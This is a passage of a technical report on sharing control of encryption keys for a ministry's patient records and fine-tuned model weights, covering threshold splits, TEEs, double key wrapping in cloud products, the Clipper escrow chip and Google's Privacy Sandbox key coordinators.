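A large quantum computer would break the exponent method, along with other older public-key methods. Threshold versions of the replacements exist but are not yet standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites designs whose results are interchangeable with those of the ordinary, unsplit method. For decryption, the ministry could then keep its usual encryption software, and only the key holders would need new tools. NIST (2026) lists 60 previews submitted in three rounds, the last ending in October. Several cover post-quantum decryption, including Adamas and THQC, but the teams haven't yet had to submit full specifications and code. A ministry signing a contract now could split the key with XOR or Shamir's scheme, which quantum computers don't threaten, and reassemble it only inside a TEE.

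### What each rule costs in risk and in downtime

Suppose each holder is available 99% of the time, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting any given holder's share in a year, and these events are independent across holders. These percentages are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Rule | Decryption available | Time unavailable per year | Attacker gets enough shares within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
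| One holder | 99% | 88 hours | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 98.01% | 174 hours | 0.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | 0.725% |
| 3-of-3 | 97.03% | 260 hours | 0.0125% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.999% | 5 minutes | 0.116% |

For 2-of-2, both holders must be available, so the figure is 0.99 × 0.99. For 2-of-3, either all three are available or exactly two are, and the two cases add up:

```
available:    0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997
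compromised:  0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.00725
```

A 2-of-3 rule is nearly three times as risky as 2-of-2 because an attacker can target any of three pairs of holders instead of one. In return, downtime falls from about a week a year to under three hours. That downtime only delays the start of new machines, since a TEE that already has the key keeps working. Permanent loss is more serious. If the 1% were instead the yearly chance that a holder loses its share for good, the yearly chance of losing everything under that key would be 2% with 2-of-2 and 0.03% with 2-of-3. For the only copy of the fine-tuned weights, 2% a year seems too high.

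Refreshing the shares improves the figures in the last column. If the holders refresh every month and each theft is a one-off copy of a share, an attacker must steal two shares in the same month, which cuts the yearly risk under 2-of-3 from 0.725% to about 0.065%. The real gain would be smaller, because an intruder who stays inside a holder's systems also gets the new share.

The 3-of-5 rule beats 2-of-3 in both respects. Adding still more holders would probably help less than the table seems to suggest, because independent holders are hard to find. Suppose the three holders in a 3-of-3 scheme all run the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it exposes every share. The risk rises from 0.0125% to just over 1%, about eighty times as much. Adding shares would barely change that figure, because almost all of the risk comes from the one flaw. A shared cloud has the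 same effect, since one stolen administrator account may open all the holders' systems. So does a shared jurisdiction, where a single court can order each holder to hand over its share. Shared infrastructure also reduces availability, because one outage can take every holder offline.

Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026) note that splitting a signing key still leaves each share exposed to attacks on the software and infrastructure that run the protocol, so they put the share-handling code inside TEEs. They tested up to 40 participants spread over four physical machines. This setup is sensible for measuring speed, but it shows why the number of participants in a scheme is a poor guide to its security. If the TEEs failed, someone who broke into one of those machines could get ten shares at once.

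### Making one holder's consent compulsory

The obvious group of holders for the key to the patient records is the ministry, the host and the trustee, under a 2-of-3 rule. Three pairs can then decrypt:

- ministry and host
- ministry and trustee
- host and trustee

The last pair, the host and the trustee, excludes the ministry. The host already has the encrypted files, so if the trustee agrees, or a court orders it to, they can read every patient's record even if the ministry objects. The table's figures don't reflect this because they treat all holders as equally likely to cause trouble. If the host is already working against the ministry, an attacker needs only one more share, and the chance of getting one from either remaining holder is 9.75% a year, almost twice the risk of leaving the whole key with one careful holder.

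A 3-of-3 rule would give the ministry a veto, but it would give one to the host and the trustee as well. Shamir warned that individual vetoes "can paralyze the activities of the group". What the ministry wants is a rule that always requires its own share and can do without any one of the others. Combining the two methods produces one: "the ministry and any two of three trustees". The software first splits the key with XOR into a ministry share and a trustee share. It then splits the trustee share with Shamir's scheme. Using the same four-bit key:

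```
key             0111
ministry share  1010
trustee share   1101 = 13

g(x) = 13 + 6x  (mod 17)
trustee 1:  2      trustee 2:  8      trustee 3:  14
```

Trustees 2 and 3 can work out that the slope is 6 and the trustee share is 13, which is 1101 in binary. XORing this with the ministry's share, 1010, gives the key, 0111. All three trustees together can recover only 1101, which is useless without the ministry's share.

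The ministry must be available along with at least two trustees, and an attacker must compromise the ministry as well as two trustees:

```
available:    0.99 × 0.999702 = 0.9897     (98.97%)
compromised:  0.05 × 0.00725  = 0.0003625  (about 0.036%)
```

This rule beats 2-of-2 in both respects. Nearly all the downtime comes from the ministry, which could split its own share 2-of-3 among its offices. On the same assumptions, availability would rise to 99.94% and the yearly risk would fall to about 0.005%. But offices of one ministry probably share administrators and software, so the risk figure is too low.

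Shamir's scheme can implement the same rule without XOR by giving some holders more than one share. In a 4-of-5 scheme where the ministry has two shares and each of the three trustees has one, the trustees can't decrypt without the ministry, and the ministry needs any two of them. The XOR version is probably easier to run, because the ministry can replace a trustee by re-dividing the trustee share without changing its own. It also works for threshold decryption if addition replaces XOR. For example, the key 7 is 11 + 13 modulo 17, so the ministry would contribute R¹¹ and the trustees would jointly contribute R¹³.

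Decrypting the fine-tuned weights should require both the ministry and the developer. A plain XOR split between them does this, but it lets either one block decryption, and the key is lost if either loses its share. Each can guard against loss by dividing its own share among several places it controls, such as the ministry's offices. Splitting cannot prevent deadlock if either party refuses to contribute, so the contract must specify what happens in that case. It must also name the trustees, and the ministry has only one candidate so far.

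### Graphcore: every party contributes to the output key

A training design from Graphcore, a British chip company, and Microsoft Research comes close to what the ministry and the developer need. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes TEE features added to Graphcore's AI processor so that several parties could train a model on pooled data without trusting the host. A separate security chip on the board manages the keys.

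Each party encrypts its data with its own key and uploads it. The security chip issues signed evidence about the hardware, the training job and the other participants. A party that is satisfied with the evidence sends the chip its data key and a fresh secret number, encrypted so that the host cannot read either. The chip puts all the secret numbers through a key derivation function, which turns them into keys that look random:

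```
checkpoint key   = KDF(all parties' secret numbers, "ck")
final-model key  = KDF(all parties' secret numbers, "m")
```

Checkpoints are copies of the partly trained model, saved so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. To resume from one, every party has to resend its secret number. As with an XOR split, anyone missing even one number cannot work out either key. The keys are unpredictable as long as at least one party chose its number honestly.

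Both keys exist whole inside the security chip and the encryption circuits of the AI processor. The agreement determines what happens to the final-model key afterwards. The parties can exchange their secret numbers, which lets each compute the whole key and open the model alone. Or the chip can send the key to receivers named in the evidence that everyone checked, which may include another TEE that will run the model. The second option looks much better for the ministry and the developer, because if they named an inference TEE as the only receiver, neither would ever have the key to the fine-tuned weights.

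Vaswani and colleagues built the hardware features into a real chip and trained small image-recognition models on it. Protection added 3% to the training time of the largest model. But the board was a development prototype with a single processor, and the software couldn't yet resume securely from a checkpoint, so the step that requires everyone to agree a second time was designed but not implemented. Someone with physical access to the board, as the host has in the ministry's case, could also tap the connection between the security chip and the processor and read the keys passing along it. Vaswani and colleagues say that a later generation could fix this by moving the security functions onto the processor itself.

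### EigenAI: shares for attested machines

EigenAI, a platform from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, uses threshold keys to settle disputes about whether an operator ran an AI model honestly. The paper *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the operator runs the model, encrypts the request and answer with a public key, and publishes the ciphertext. If someone challenges the answer, a committee of verifiers decrypts the request and runs the same model again. The software always gives identical output on identical hardware, so any difference counts against the operator, who forfeits a deposit.

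The n nodes of a key network each hold a share of the matching private key, and any t shares are enough to rebuild it. Each verifier starts a TEE with the approved program. Every node independently checks the TEE's attestation and, if it passes, sends its share over an encrypted connection. The TEE rebuilds the private key in its memory, decrypts the request, reruns the model and erases the key.

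Each verifier's TEE assembles the private key once for every challenge. This works like Shamir's cheque-signing machine, but with the key better protected. All requests and answers are encrypted under the same public key until the network replaces it, and the ciphertexts are published. If a single verifier's TEE leaked the private key, whoever obtained it could read everything published during that period. Replacing the key regularly limits the damage. Threshold decryption would limit it further, because the nodes would decrypt only the disputed record and no TEE would ever have the private key.

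Splitting the key across the threshold network protects the published archive, but not the data during the original run. A table in the paper lists the operator as never seeing plaintext, yet the operator runs the model on the request and encrypts the result only afterwards. Evidence that this run took place in a TEE is optional. Unless the agreement also required a TEE for the original run, a host in the operator's position could read the patients' data as it arrived.

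EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS* describes a threshold key network for EigenCompute, a sister product that runs customers' programs in TEEs. Two-thirds of the operators would have to cooperate to reach a key, and the launch was planned for the first quarter of 2026. In mid-2026 the same documentation still listed the network as in development, with Eigen Labs running a single key node on Google's cloud. EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model* acknowledges that the company currently has access to the keys and could in theory decrypt the settings that customers store with their programs, which often include passwords. A ministry that is offered a threshold key service should ask how many nodes hold shares today and who runs each of them.

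## What does a second layer of encryption add?

Two parties can share control of a key without splitting it if each encrypts it in turn. The ministry and the trustee would each keep their own ordinary key, and anyone who wanted to read the records would need both parties to cooperate. Cloud companies sell several products that work roughly like this, and customers often buy them to keep the cloud company from reading their data. Whether the products prevent this depends mostly on who removes the last layer of encryption and on which machine.

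### Wrapping the key twice

Suppose the patient records fill 4 terabytes and a single 32-byte data key, D, encrypts all of them. The trustee wraps D with its own key, T, and the ministry then wraps the result with its key, M:

```
C  = Encrypt(D, records)     4 terabytes
D1 = Wrap(T, D)              a few dozen bytes
D2 = Wrap(M, D1)             a few dozen bytes
```

The host stores C and D2. To read the records, the parties have to remove the layers in reverse order:

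| Step | Who acts | What that party sees |
|---|---|---|
| Send D2 to the ministry | Host | Only ciphertext |
| Remove the outer layer with M | Ministry | D1, which is still wrapped |
| Remove the inner layer with T | Trustee | D itself |
| Decrypt C with D | Program on the host's machine | D and the records |

In this order the trustee learns D, so it would need only a copy of C to read every patient's record. If the ministry instead wraps D first and the trustee second, the trustee handles only a wrapped key. The ministry sees D, but it is already allowed to read the records. The trustee can still veto access by refusing to remove its layer.

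Changing a wrapping key, like admitting another agency, takes almost no work. To replace M in the original order, the ministry can unwrap D2, wrap D1 under a new key and delete the old D2 without the trustee. Replacing T takes both parties, because the ministry must remove its layer before the trustee can change its own.

If D itself leaks, new wrapping keys don't help, and the ministry has to encrypt all the records again under a new data key. The records are 125 billion times as large as the 32-byte key. Re-encrypting them at one gigabyte per second takes a little over an hour, but the ministry also has to replace every backup and do the work on a machine it trusts with the plaintext.

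When a customer "rotates" a key, cloud services usually change only the wrapping key. OpenAI's enterprise key management option lets business customers keep a master key in their own cloud account. After a rotation, OpenAI uses the new key material for new data but does not re-encrypt old data, according to its *EKM Technical FAQ*. Microsoft likewise tells customers in its *Double Key Encryption FAQ* to keep the old key so that old documents still open. After a suspected theft, the ministry should therefore ask which key a rotation would change.

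### Encrypting the data twice

The ministry could instead encrypt the records themselves a second time, under another data key, E:

```
C2 = Encrypt(E, Encrypt(D, records))
```

A thief who gets only D can't read the data, which is an advantage over wrapping D twice. The second layer also helps if one of the two encryption programs has a flaw. But the machine has to process all 4 terabytes twice whenever it reads the whole dataset, and it has to process all of it again to replace either data key. The program also needs D and E at the same time, so an intruder on that machine would probably get both.

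Double encryption makes more sense when the layers are removed in different places. Google Cloud's *Split-trust Encryption Tool* describes a common case, in which a customer encrypts a file before uploading it and Google's storage service adds a second layer. Google removes its layer when it returns the file, but the customer's layer stays on until the file reaches the customer's program.

Product names can mislead readers about what the second layer encrypts. AWS uses the term "double encryption" for its external key store, and Microsoft has a product called Double Key Encryption, but when either protects a file, the second layer encrypts a small key or a piece of metadata, not the file itself.

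### Two layers compared with two shares

Two layers of encryption enforce the same rule as a 2-of-2 split and carry the same risk of permanent loss. In practice, the two schemes differ in how the parties run them.

With layers, each party has a complete key that can stay in its own HSM, and commercial key services already support ordinary wrapping. Splitting a key needs special software, and the holders have to refresh their shares together. But holders can contribute shares in any order, while parties have to remove layers in sequence. A layer that uses an older public-key method is also vulnerable to quantum computers, unlike an XOR share.

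Layers are also clumsy when a rule requires only some of the holders. To let any two of three parties decrypt, the ministry would need three double-wrapped copies of D, one for each pair. A 3-of-5 rule would need ten copies with three layers each, whereas Shamir's scheme needs five shares. The copies are tiny, so storage isn't a problem, but someone has to track them all and replace the right ones when a holder leaves.

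### Who removes the last layer in three products

Double Key Encryption protects Office documents that an organisation wants to store in Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?*, the Office program on the user's computer fetches two public keys, one from Microsoft's cloud and one from a service that the customer controls. The program then encrypts the part of the document's metadata that controls access, first with the customer's key and then with Microsoft's. When Microsoft removes its outer layer, the metadata is still encrypted with the customer's key.

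Thales' *Microsoft Double Key Encryption (DKE) Resources*, documentation from a company that sells key managers, concludes that Microsoft "cannot independently access this content". That looks right for stored files, but once a user opens a document, its secrecy depends on the Office program, which Microsoft also writes. In older versions, other Microsoft 365 services could access an open document unless the organisation switched off the features that analyse content.

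External key management reverses the order of the layers. According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS's key service creates a data key when a customer uploads a file. It wraps the data key with its own key and sends the wrapped copy to the customer's key manager, which adds the outer layer. AWS's storage service receives the data key in plaintext, encrypts the file with it, destroys the plaintext key and stores the double-wrapped copy. When someone downloads the file, the customer's key manager removes the outer layer before AWS's key service removes the inner one.

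The customer's key manager therefore never sees the data key, but AWS does. AWS points out that neither side can decrypt the double-wrapped key alone. This protects a stolen copy, but in normal operation the customer's key manager removes its layer whenever AWS asks. The customer can't decrypt the files outside AWS, even with its own key, so a ministry that wanted to leave would first have to export its data through AWS.

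Google Cloud offers a similar service, which also covers data stored in Vertex AI, its platform for AI models. Customers can choose to receive a reason with each request for their key, and they can refuse requests whose reason they don't accept. But Google supplies the reason, so customers still have to trust that it is true.

Google's Split-Trust Encryption Tool is really a way of splitting a key. According to Google Cloud's documentation, it can divide the data key into Shamir shares and wrap each share under a different key. One wrapping key can be held in a key service inside Google Cloud and the other in a service outside it. Each service unwraps only its own share, so neither obtains the data key, which the tool reassembles on the machine that will use the data. To read the data, the operators of both services would have to collude and also obtain the ciphertext.

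| Product | Inner layer | Outer layer | Who gets the plaintext data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Key Encryption | Customer | Microsoft | Customer |
| AWS external key store | AWS | Customer | AWS |
| Split-Trust Encryption Tool | None (each share has one layer) | None | Machine running the tool |

The tool also reports which wrapping keys it used, so a user can notice if someone has substituted a key with looser release conditions. Users have to set it up with care, because the sample configuration lists two keys in the same Google Cloud project, and the split would not keep Google out if Google held both. Google Cloud says the tool is not an officially supported product.

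### A split key behind AWS's key store

Better protection for the customer's key does not change what AWS sees. In *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM* (2026), a developer who blogs as jeremylem connected AWS's key service to a key on a personal computer. In a follow-up experiment, jeremylem replaced that key with a 2-of-3 threshold key. One share was with the cloud company Scaleway in Paris, another was with Exoscale in Geneva, and the third was an offline backup.

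For each request from AWS, the Paris and Geneva services apply their shares separately. The Paris service combines the two results into an encryption key, uses it to add or remove the outer layer, and then erases the key. The published logs show one encryption and four decryptions, each with a matching entry in Geneva. The Geneva service never receives data, but its operator would notice a sudden surge in requests and could shut the service down.

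jeremylem argues that nobody could therefore decrypt large amounts of data unnoticed. This seems too optimistic. The same key identifier always produces the same encryption key, so a dishonest operator in Paris could keep a copy after one request and answer AWS's later requests without Geneva. The Geneva log would show a single ordinary entry, and shutting down the Geneva service would come too late.

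Even if both operators are honest, AWS still reads the file. When a user downloads it, AWS obtains the data key, decrypts the file and sends it out. jeremylem acknowledges that this is unavoidable with server-side encryption, in which the storage provider does the encrypting. In the same post, jeremylem also concedes that a government could compel AWS to keep plaintext during normal operation. The post's claim that a subpoena to AWS is "mathematically useless" because AWS has no share of the key is therefore true only of the stored ciphertext.

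### When customer-held keys keep the provider out

| Situation | What the provider or thief can read |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the provider's disks | Nothing, without the customer's cooperation |
| The customer refuses all further key requests | Nothing new, once the data keys in the provider's memory expire |
| The provider kept plaintext or data keys from earlier | Whatever it kept, or whatever those keys decrypt |
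| The provider serves a file or runs a model on it | The data in that file |

The last row also applies to AI companies' customer-key options. OpenAI never sees the customer's master key, but it creates the data keys, asks the customer's key service to unwrap them, and decrypts the conversations itself, because its models could not answer otherwise. The customer can log each unwrapping request, but OpenAI keeps data keys in memory and reuses them, so the log doesn't show how often OpenAI decrypted anything.

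Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a similar option that covers only data Anthropic stores after the key takes effect. In June 2026, Anthropic said the customer's key did not cover caches or data with a lifetime under 24 hours. These options still protect stored conversations, but a ministry would need something else to hide its prompts from the company running the model.

In November 2025, Privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection commissioners, adopted a resolution on public bodies' use of international cloud software. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, the resolution allows public bodies to put sensitive personal data there only if they encrypt the data themselves and the provider has no access to the key. A service that asks the customer to unwrap data keys would probably not meet this condition, because the provider receives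 the key that decrypts the data.

Many customers don't need an external key. *Cloud cryptography demystified* (2024), a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits, advises Google Cloud users that they almost certainly don't need one unless someone has told them they do. When AWS launched its external key store in 2022, it recommended the service only to customers with a regulatory or compliance need. Other customers had asked for it, but AWS says they all settled for its ordinary key service after weighing the operating cost.

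### Removing the last layer inside a TEE

The ministry can narrow the gap by allowing only an attested TEE to receive the data key. Thales' *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources* describes an external key manager that unwraps a data key only for a verified confidential virtual machine, a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine. A newer version of the documentation adds that the data key stays encrypted between the key manager and the program that needs it, so the cloud company's own key service can pass it along without being able to read it.

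With the ministry's layer on the inside, the release would work like this:

1. The ministry encrypts the records on its own computers, wraps D with M and has the trustee add the outer layer. It then uploads the encrypted records and the double-wrapped key.
2. The TEE sends the double-wrapped key and its attestation to the trustee. If the evidence passes, the trustee removes its layer and encrypts the result so that only this TEE can read it.
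3. The TEE sends the remaining wrapped key and its attestation to the ministry. The ministry makes its own check, unwraps D and sends D back, again encrypted for this TEE.
4. The TEE decrypts the records in protected memory.

This keeps the host out only if the ministry encrypts the records before uploading them. If a storage service like AWS's encrypted them on arrival instead, the host would have the plaintext before the TEE was involved. jeremylem likewise advises anyone who regards the cloud provider itself as the threat to encrypt before uploading or not use the cloud.

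In this arrangement, the second layer adds a second attestation check. If the ministry's key-release policy still lists a program with a known flaw, the trustee can refuse the request. This works only if the trustee keeps its own list of approved programs and does its own checking, since a trustee that copies the ministry's list will copy its mistakes. Neither layer protects D once it is inside a TEE that leaks.

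The fine-tuned weights need a different final step, because if the ministry or the developer removed the last layer on its own server, it would learn the data key. Each could instead send its wrapping key to the TEE, which would remove both layers, but many HSMs are set up never to release their keys. It is probably simpler to split the data key and have each party send its share to the TEE, as Google's tool allows.

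### What stops working

A search engine has to read the documents or an index made from them, and an index reveals much of what the documents contain. Microsoft sells both sides of this trade. Microsoft says that the encryption behind Customer Key, another of its products, isn't designed to block its own staff from the data, and customers authorise it to use their keys so that search and malware filtering work. With Double Key Encryption, Microsoft can't read the stored files, and customers lose:

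- content search and indexing
- eDiscovery, which finds documents for legal cases
- malware and spam checks that need to read attachments
- viewing and editing documents together in a web browser
- Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, even while the document is open

Microsoft suggests reserving Double Key Encryption for the most sensitive data, which it puts at about 5% of what a typical organisation holds.

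Customers of AI companies can lose features when they encrypt their data with their own keys. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that organisations with customer-managed keys can't search their past chats. In June 2026, Anthropic also switched off memory for its managed agents when a customer used its own key. Customer-managed keys were not yet available to organisations that had enabled Anthropic's support for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. OpenAI withholds apps that sync data, and anything still in testing, from customers who use their own keys. Both companies have to decrypt conversations to answer them, so encryption doesn't strictly rule these features out. But a search index or an agent's memory is another store of sensitive text, which the company would also have to bring under the customer's key.

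External key stores don't support some key features, including automatic rotation and keys that work in several regions, according to AWS's *KMS keys in external key stores*.

The ministry would lose any service that requires the host to read the records, including search. To keep search, it could run a search program inside the TEE and encrypt the index under D, like the records. The ministry and the trustee would then have to review and approve that program too, and again after each update.

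## Who should hold a share or a recovery copy as a third party?

A co-holder is a trustee that removes one layer of encryption or contributes one share of a key. It can consent to a request or refuse it, but it can't decrypt anything alone. An escrow agent holds a key, or the missing part of one, and hands it over once certain conditions are met, such as a court declaring the developer bankrupt. A co-holder may have to answer requests every day, while an escrow agent may not receive one for years.

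| What goes wrong | If the trustee is a co-holder | If the trustee is an escrow agent |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't respond | No new machine can get the key | Daily work goes on, but a lost key stays lost |
| It approves a bad request | The other holders can still refuse | The wrong person may get a working key |
| It loses what it holds | Decryption may stop for good | The owner can deposit another copy |
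| It closes down | Everyone notices at once | Perhaps nobody notices for years |

The threshold determines whether a trustee with one share is a co-holder or an escrow agent. Suppose the ministry, the developer and the trustee each have one share of the key to the fine-tuned weights. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the trustee is a co-holder. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it is in effect an escrow agent, because it isn't needed while the other two cooperate, but if one of them disappears or refuses, it can complete the key with the other. This would settle a deadlock, but it would also let the trustee and the developer open the weights without the ministry.

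### What a recovery copy is good for

Even the best-known critics of escrow accept that owners sometimes need to recover keys. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998; first published in May 1997) says that recovery is useful for stored data the owner can't reproduce, but that it doesn't always require a third party. An organisation can divide a key among several employees, keep a backup of the plaintext or put a spare key in a bank's safe deposit box.

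Any of these third parties would be adequate for the patient records. The fine-tuned weights are a better case for escrow, since neither the ministry nor the developer would be happy for the other to hold a recovery copy of the key.

Escrow can also keep a service running. If the developer went bankrupt, the ministry could lose a model that its hospitals depend on. A trustee with a recovery copy of the key to the original weights could release the key to an approved TEE, so the hospitals would keep the model without the ministry ever seeing the weights. The contract would have to define the trigger narrowly, as a court's insolvency ruling or a set number of days without service. If the trigger were something like "failure to support the model", the trustee would have to judge a dispute between its two clients.

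Lawful access is the most contested reason for escrow. NIST (1994) argued that most Americans then had little privacy on their telephones and fax machines, and that escrow would give them strong encryption while preserving authorised wiretaps. In the ministry's project, the closest equivalent would be an inquiry after the model had harmed patients. The ministry and the developer might both prefer to keep the logs closed, but an independent escrow agent could open them for the investigator.

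### The Clipper chip

The US government tried escrow for lawful access in the 1990s. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls too strongly for wiretappers to decrypt. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to a new escrow chip, Clipper, and made the chip public in April 1993. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's research laboratory at the time, describes these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The government offered companies strong encryption they could export freely, when exporting other strong encryption required an arms licence.

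Each chip had a serial number and a permanent unit key. For every call, the two chips used a fresh session key, and each sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field:

```
access field = Encrypt(family key,
    serial number                  32 bits
    Encrypt(unit key, session key) 80 bits
    checksum                       16 bits)
```

All the chips shared the family key. To listen to a call, investigators would follow these steps:

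1. Record the encrypted call, including the access field.
2. Decrypt the access field with the family key and read the serial number.
3. Give the serial number to the two escrow agencies, each of which returns its share of that chip's unit key.
4. XOR the two shares to get the unit key.
5. Use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

Neither agency could decrypt a call alone, which is a sound use of a 2-of-2 split. But the investigators ended up with the whole unit key, which could also decrypt every other call the device made, so the encryption did not limit them to the calls a warrant covered.

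The government also asked people to trust the escrow agents before it had named them. According to the Federal Register (1994), 7 federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals objected that it had proposed the standard without announcing details of the escrow system, including who the agents would be.

In 1994 Blaze found a way around the escrow. A chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid access field, but it checked validity only by the field's 16-bit checksum. With only 65,536 possible checksums, a user could try random fields until one passed. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the access field would be useless to investigators. NIST replied that the chip still met its basic objective. That was fair for ordinary users, who had no reason to tamper with the chip, but investigators most wanted to hear the people who did.

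The flaw Blaze found leaked no secrets, but it made recovery fail with no sign of trouble until somebody needed it. Any escrow agent can likewise store a useless key for years without noticing, which is one reason to hold recovery drills.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that the scheme would have failed anyway. A growing database of everyone's keys was an obvious target. Encryption software was becoming almost free, while AT&T's Clipper device cost over $1,000, and no other company released a full product based on the system. Criminals could use something else. The government tried several revised schemes and gave up by the end of the decade, when it relaxed the export rules. NIST did not withdraw the formal specification, *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), as obsolete until October 2015.

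Police managed without key escrow, at least for a while. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when US investigators met encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretap cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He attributes this to the plaintext or the keys usually being on an ordinary computer that investigators could reach. That explanation applies less to data that exists only inside a TEE, such as the fine-tuned weights, but it still holds for the patient records, which the ministry also has on its own machines.

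### Which objections apply to a voluntary trustee?

In their report on government schemes, Abelson and colleagues trace many of the worst problems to three government demands: access had to be secret from the key's owner, cover all encryption, and be fast. US rules at the time gave recovery agents two hours to answer a request, day or night. With over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, a recovery agent would often have had to check a stranger's credentials in a hurry.

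In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) returned to the subject when law enforcement again called for guaranteed access. They expected a mandate to do more damage than it would have done in the 1990s, because it could now introduce flaws into millions of apps and connected services. They also asked how such a system could work across borders when every government could demand the same access.

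Most of this doesn't apply to a trustee that the ministry and the developer choose themselves. They know the trustee exists and can insist on hearing about every request. They need recovery for only a few keys and can usually wait several days to get a key back.

Both reports also object that mandatory access would undo forward secrecy, the practice of destroying the key to a conversation once it ends so that nobody can decrypt a recording later. This matters to the ministry too, so the trustee should never receive the keys that protect prompts and answers in transit. That remedy is easy because the parties can make new keys if a connection fails.

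Another objection, which applies to any trustee, is that a store of keys attracts thieves. Abelson and colleagues describe a design they consider one of the worst, in which every customer encrypts its recovery copy with the agent's single public key, so anyone who steals the matching private key can open every copy. They note that several commercial products worked almost exactly like this. The ministry should ask for a recovery key that the trustee uses for no other customer, and the trustee should never also hold the encrypted files.

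Employees may also abuse their access because of greed, ideology or blackmail. Abelson and colleagues saw no reason to expect recovery agents to do better than other organisations whose trusted insiders had abused their access. They estimate that splitting the key between two agents, which reduces this risk, at least doubles the cost.

The objection about complexity also applies here. Most escrow proposals up to 1998 had weaknesses that people found only after the systems were built, including those from the National Security Agency, whose cryptographers were perhaps the best in the world. A trustee for three parties is much simpler than a national system, but it still adds software, staff and procedures, any of which may fail.

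Clipper's permanent unit keys show why a recovered key should open as little as possible, which is another point in the report. Using a separate wrapping key for each batch of records would limit the damage from a trustee's mistake, but it would also mean more keys to track and more requests to check.

### A split key in online advertising

Google ran a system with an outside co-holder for over two years. Its Privacy Sandbox, a project that began in 2019, tried to let advertisers count how many people who saw an advertisement went on to buy something, without following individuals around the web. In the project's Aggregation Service, the browser encrypts a report on each such purchase and sends it to an advertising company. The company can't read the reports, but it can run an approved program in a TEE that decrypts a large batch, adds up the results, mixes in random noise and outputs only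 totals.

The advertising company, much like the host in the ministry's project, runs the machine and has all the ciphertext, so the encryption has to keep it out. Two organisations called coordinators control the keys. For companies using Amazon's cloud, the consulting firm Accenture began fully operating one coordinator on 25 September 2023 under a contract with Google, which ran the other. Google's status page, *Aggregation Service*, later listed an independent coordinator on Google's own cloud as well.

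Bakos Lang, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Sandbox Aggregation Service and Coordinator*, a review by the security firm NCC Group, describe how the coordinators create and release a key:

1. A TEE at coordinator A generates a public key and a private key. It splits the private key into two shares with XOR.
2. The TEE encrypts one share for A. It encrypts the other with a key that belongs to coordinator B, whose key service lets only the approved program use it. Coordinator A runs the machine but can't read B's share.
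3. Both coordinators sign the public key. Browsers refuse to use a key that lacks either signature.
4. The advertising company starts the approved program in its own TEE. The program fetches the encrypted shares, and each coordinator's key service checks the program's fingerprint before helping to decrypt one.
5. The program joins the shares inside the TEE and decrypts the reports.
6. Before it releases any totals, the program has both coordinators record that it has used these reports.

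The last step prevents an attack that controlling the key wouldn't stop. A company that could repeatedly process the same reports in different combinations might work out what one person did by comparing the totals. The ministry could similarly have its trustee count how often each approved program has used a set of patient records.

Google's *How it works* adds that browsers get a new public key every seven days, so a stolen private key is no use for reports from later weeks. The approved program may keep a private key in memory for eight hours to save time, so a coordinator that withdrew its consent might have to wait that long for the withdrawal to take full effect.

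Seven NCC consultants spent 82 working days on the review in December 2022 and January 2023. They found no flaws in the design, but they found nine problems in the software and its settings, one of which they rated high risk. The program that split the key didn't bind B's encrypted share to the matching public key, although Google's design document required it. An attacker might have been able to replay an old share or pair a share with the wrong public key. Google had fixed this by April 2023.

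Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* presents NCC's review as confirmation of the company's claims. The review is good evidence about the design and the code. But NCC finished its work, including a follow-up check of the fixes, before Accenture took over as coordinator, so the review can't show how carefully Accenture's staff handled the keys.

The coordinators were also less separate than the system diagram suggests. In the version NCC reviewed, both coordinators and the advertising company had Amazon cloud accounts, and Google's design assumed Amazon could be trusted. Google supplied the software for everyone, though it published the source so that others could build the program and compare fingerprints. The code also accepted keys that coordinator A held alone. Anyone copying this design should remove that option, since it allows a return to a single key holder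 without a software change.

Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that both coordinators and the advertising company would have to collude to read individual reports, and they consider such collusion highly unlikely. That seems right for most advertising companies. It is less convincing when the advertising company is Google, which is also one of the coordinators, because then only Accenture is independent.

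#### What happened to the service

In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* cites low adoption and lists both browser features that produced reports for the Aggregation Service among the technologies to be retired. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a notice to Chrome developers dated 7 November, Turner (2025) said that the servers would stop computing summary reports by late December 2025. Chrome planned to remove the browser feature in version 150, due in July 2026.

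Turner's explanation is that advertisers no longer needed the replacement because Chrome had decided to keep third-party cookies, the older technology for following people between websites. Accenture's role on Amazon's cloud lasted about two years and three months and ended because the company that had hired it as trustee changed its plans.

Advertisers could cope with this, since they had other ways to measure sales. If the ministry's trustee closed down on seven weeks' notice, the ministry and the developer would have to move the key to the fine-tuned weights before the deadline or risk losing their only copy. They would need the right to a final release, in which the trustee helps wrap the key for a successor.

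### Collusion and court orders

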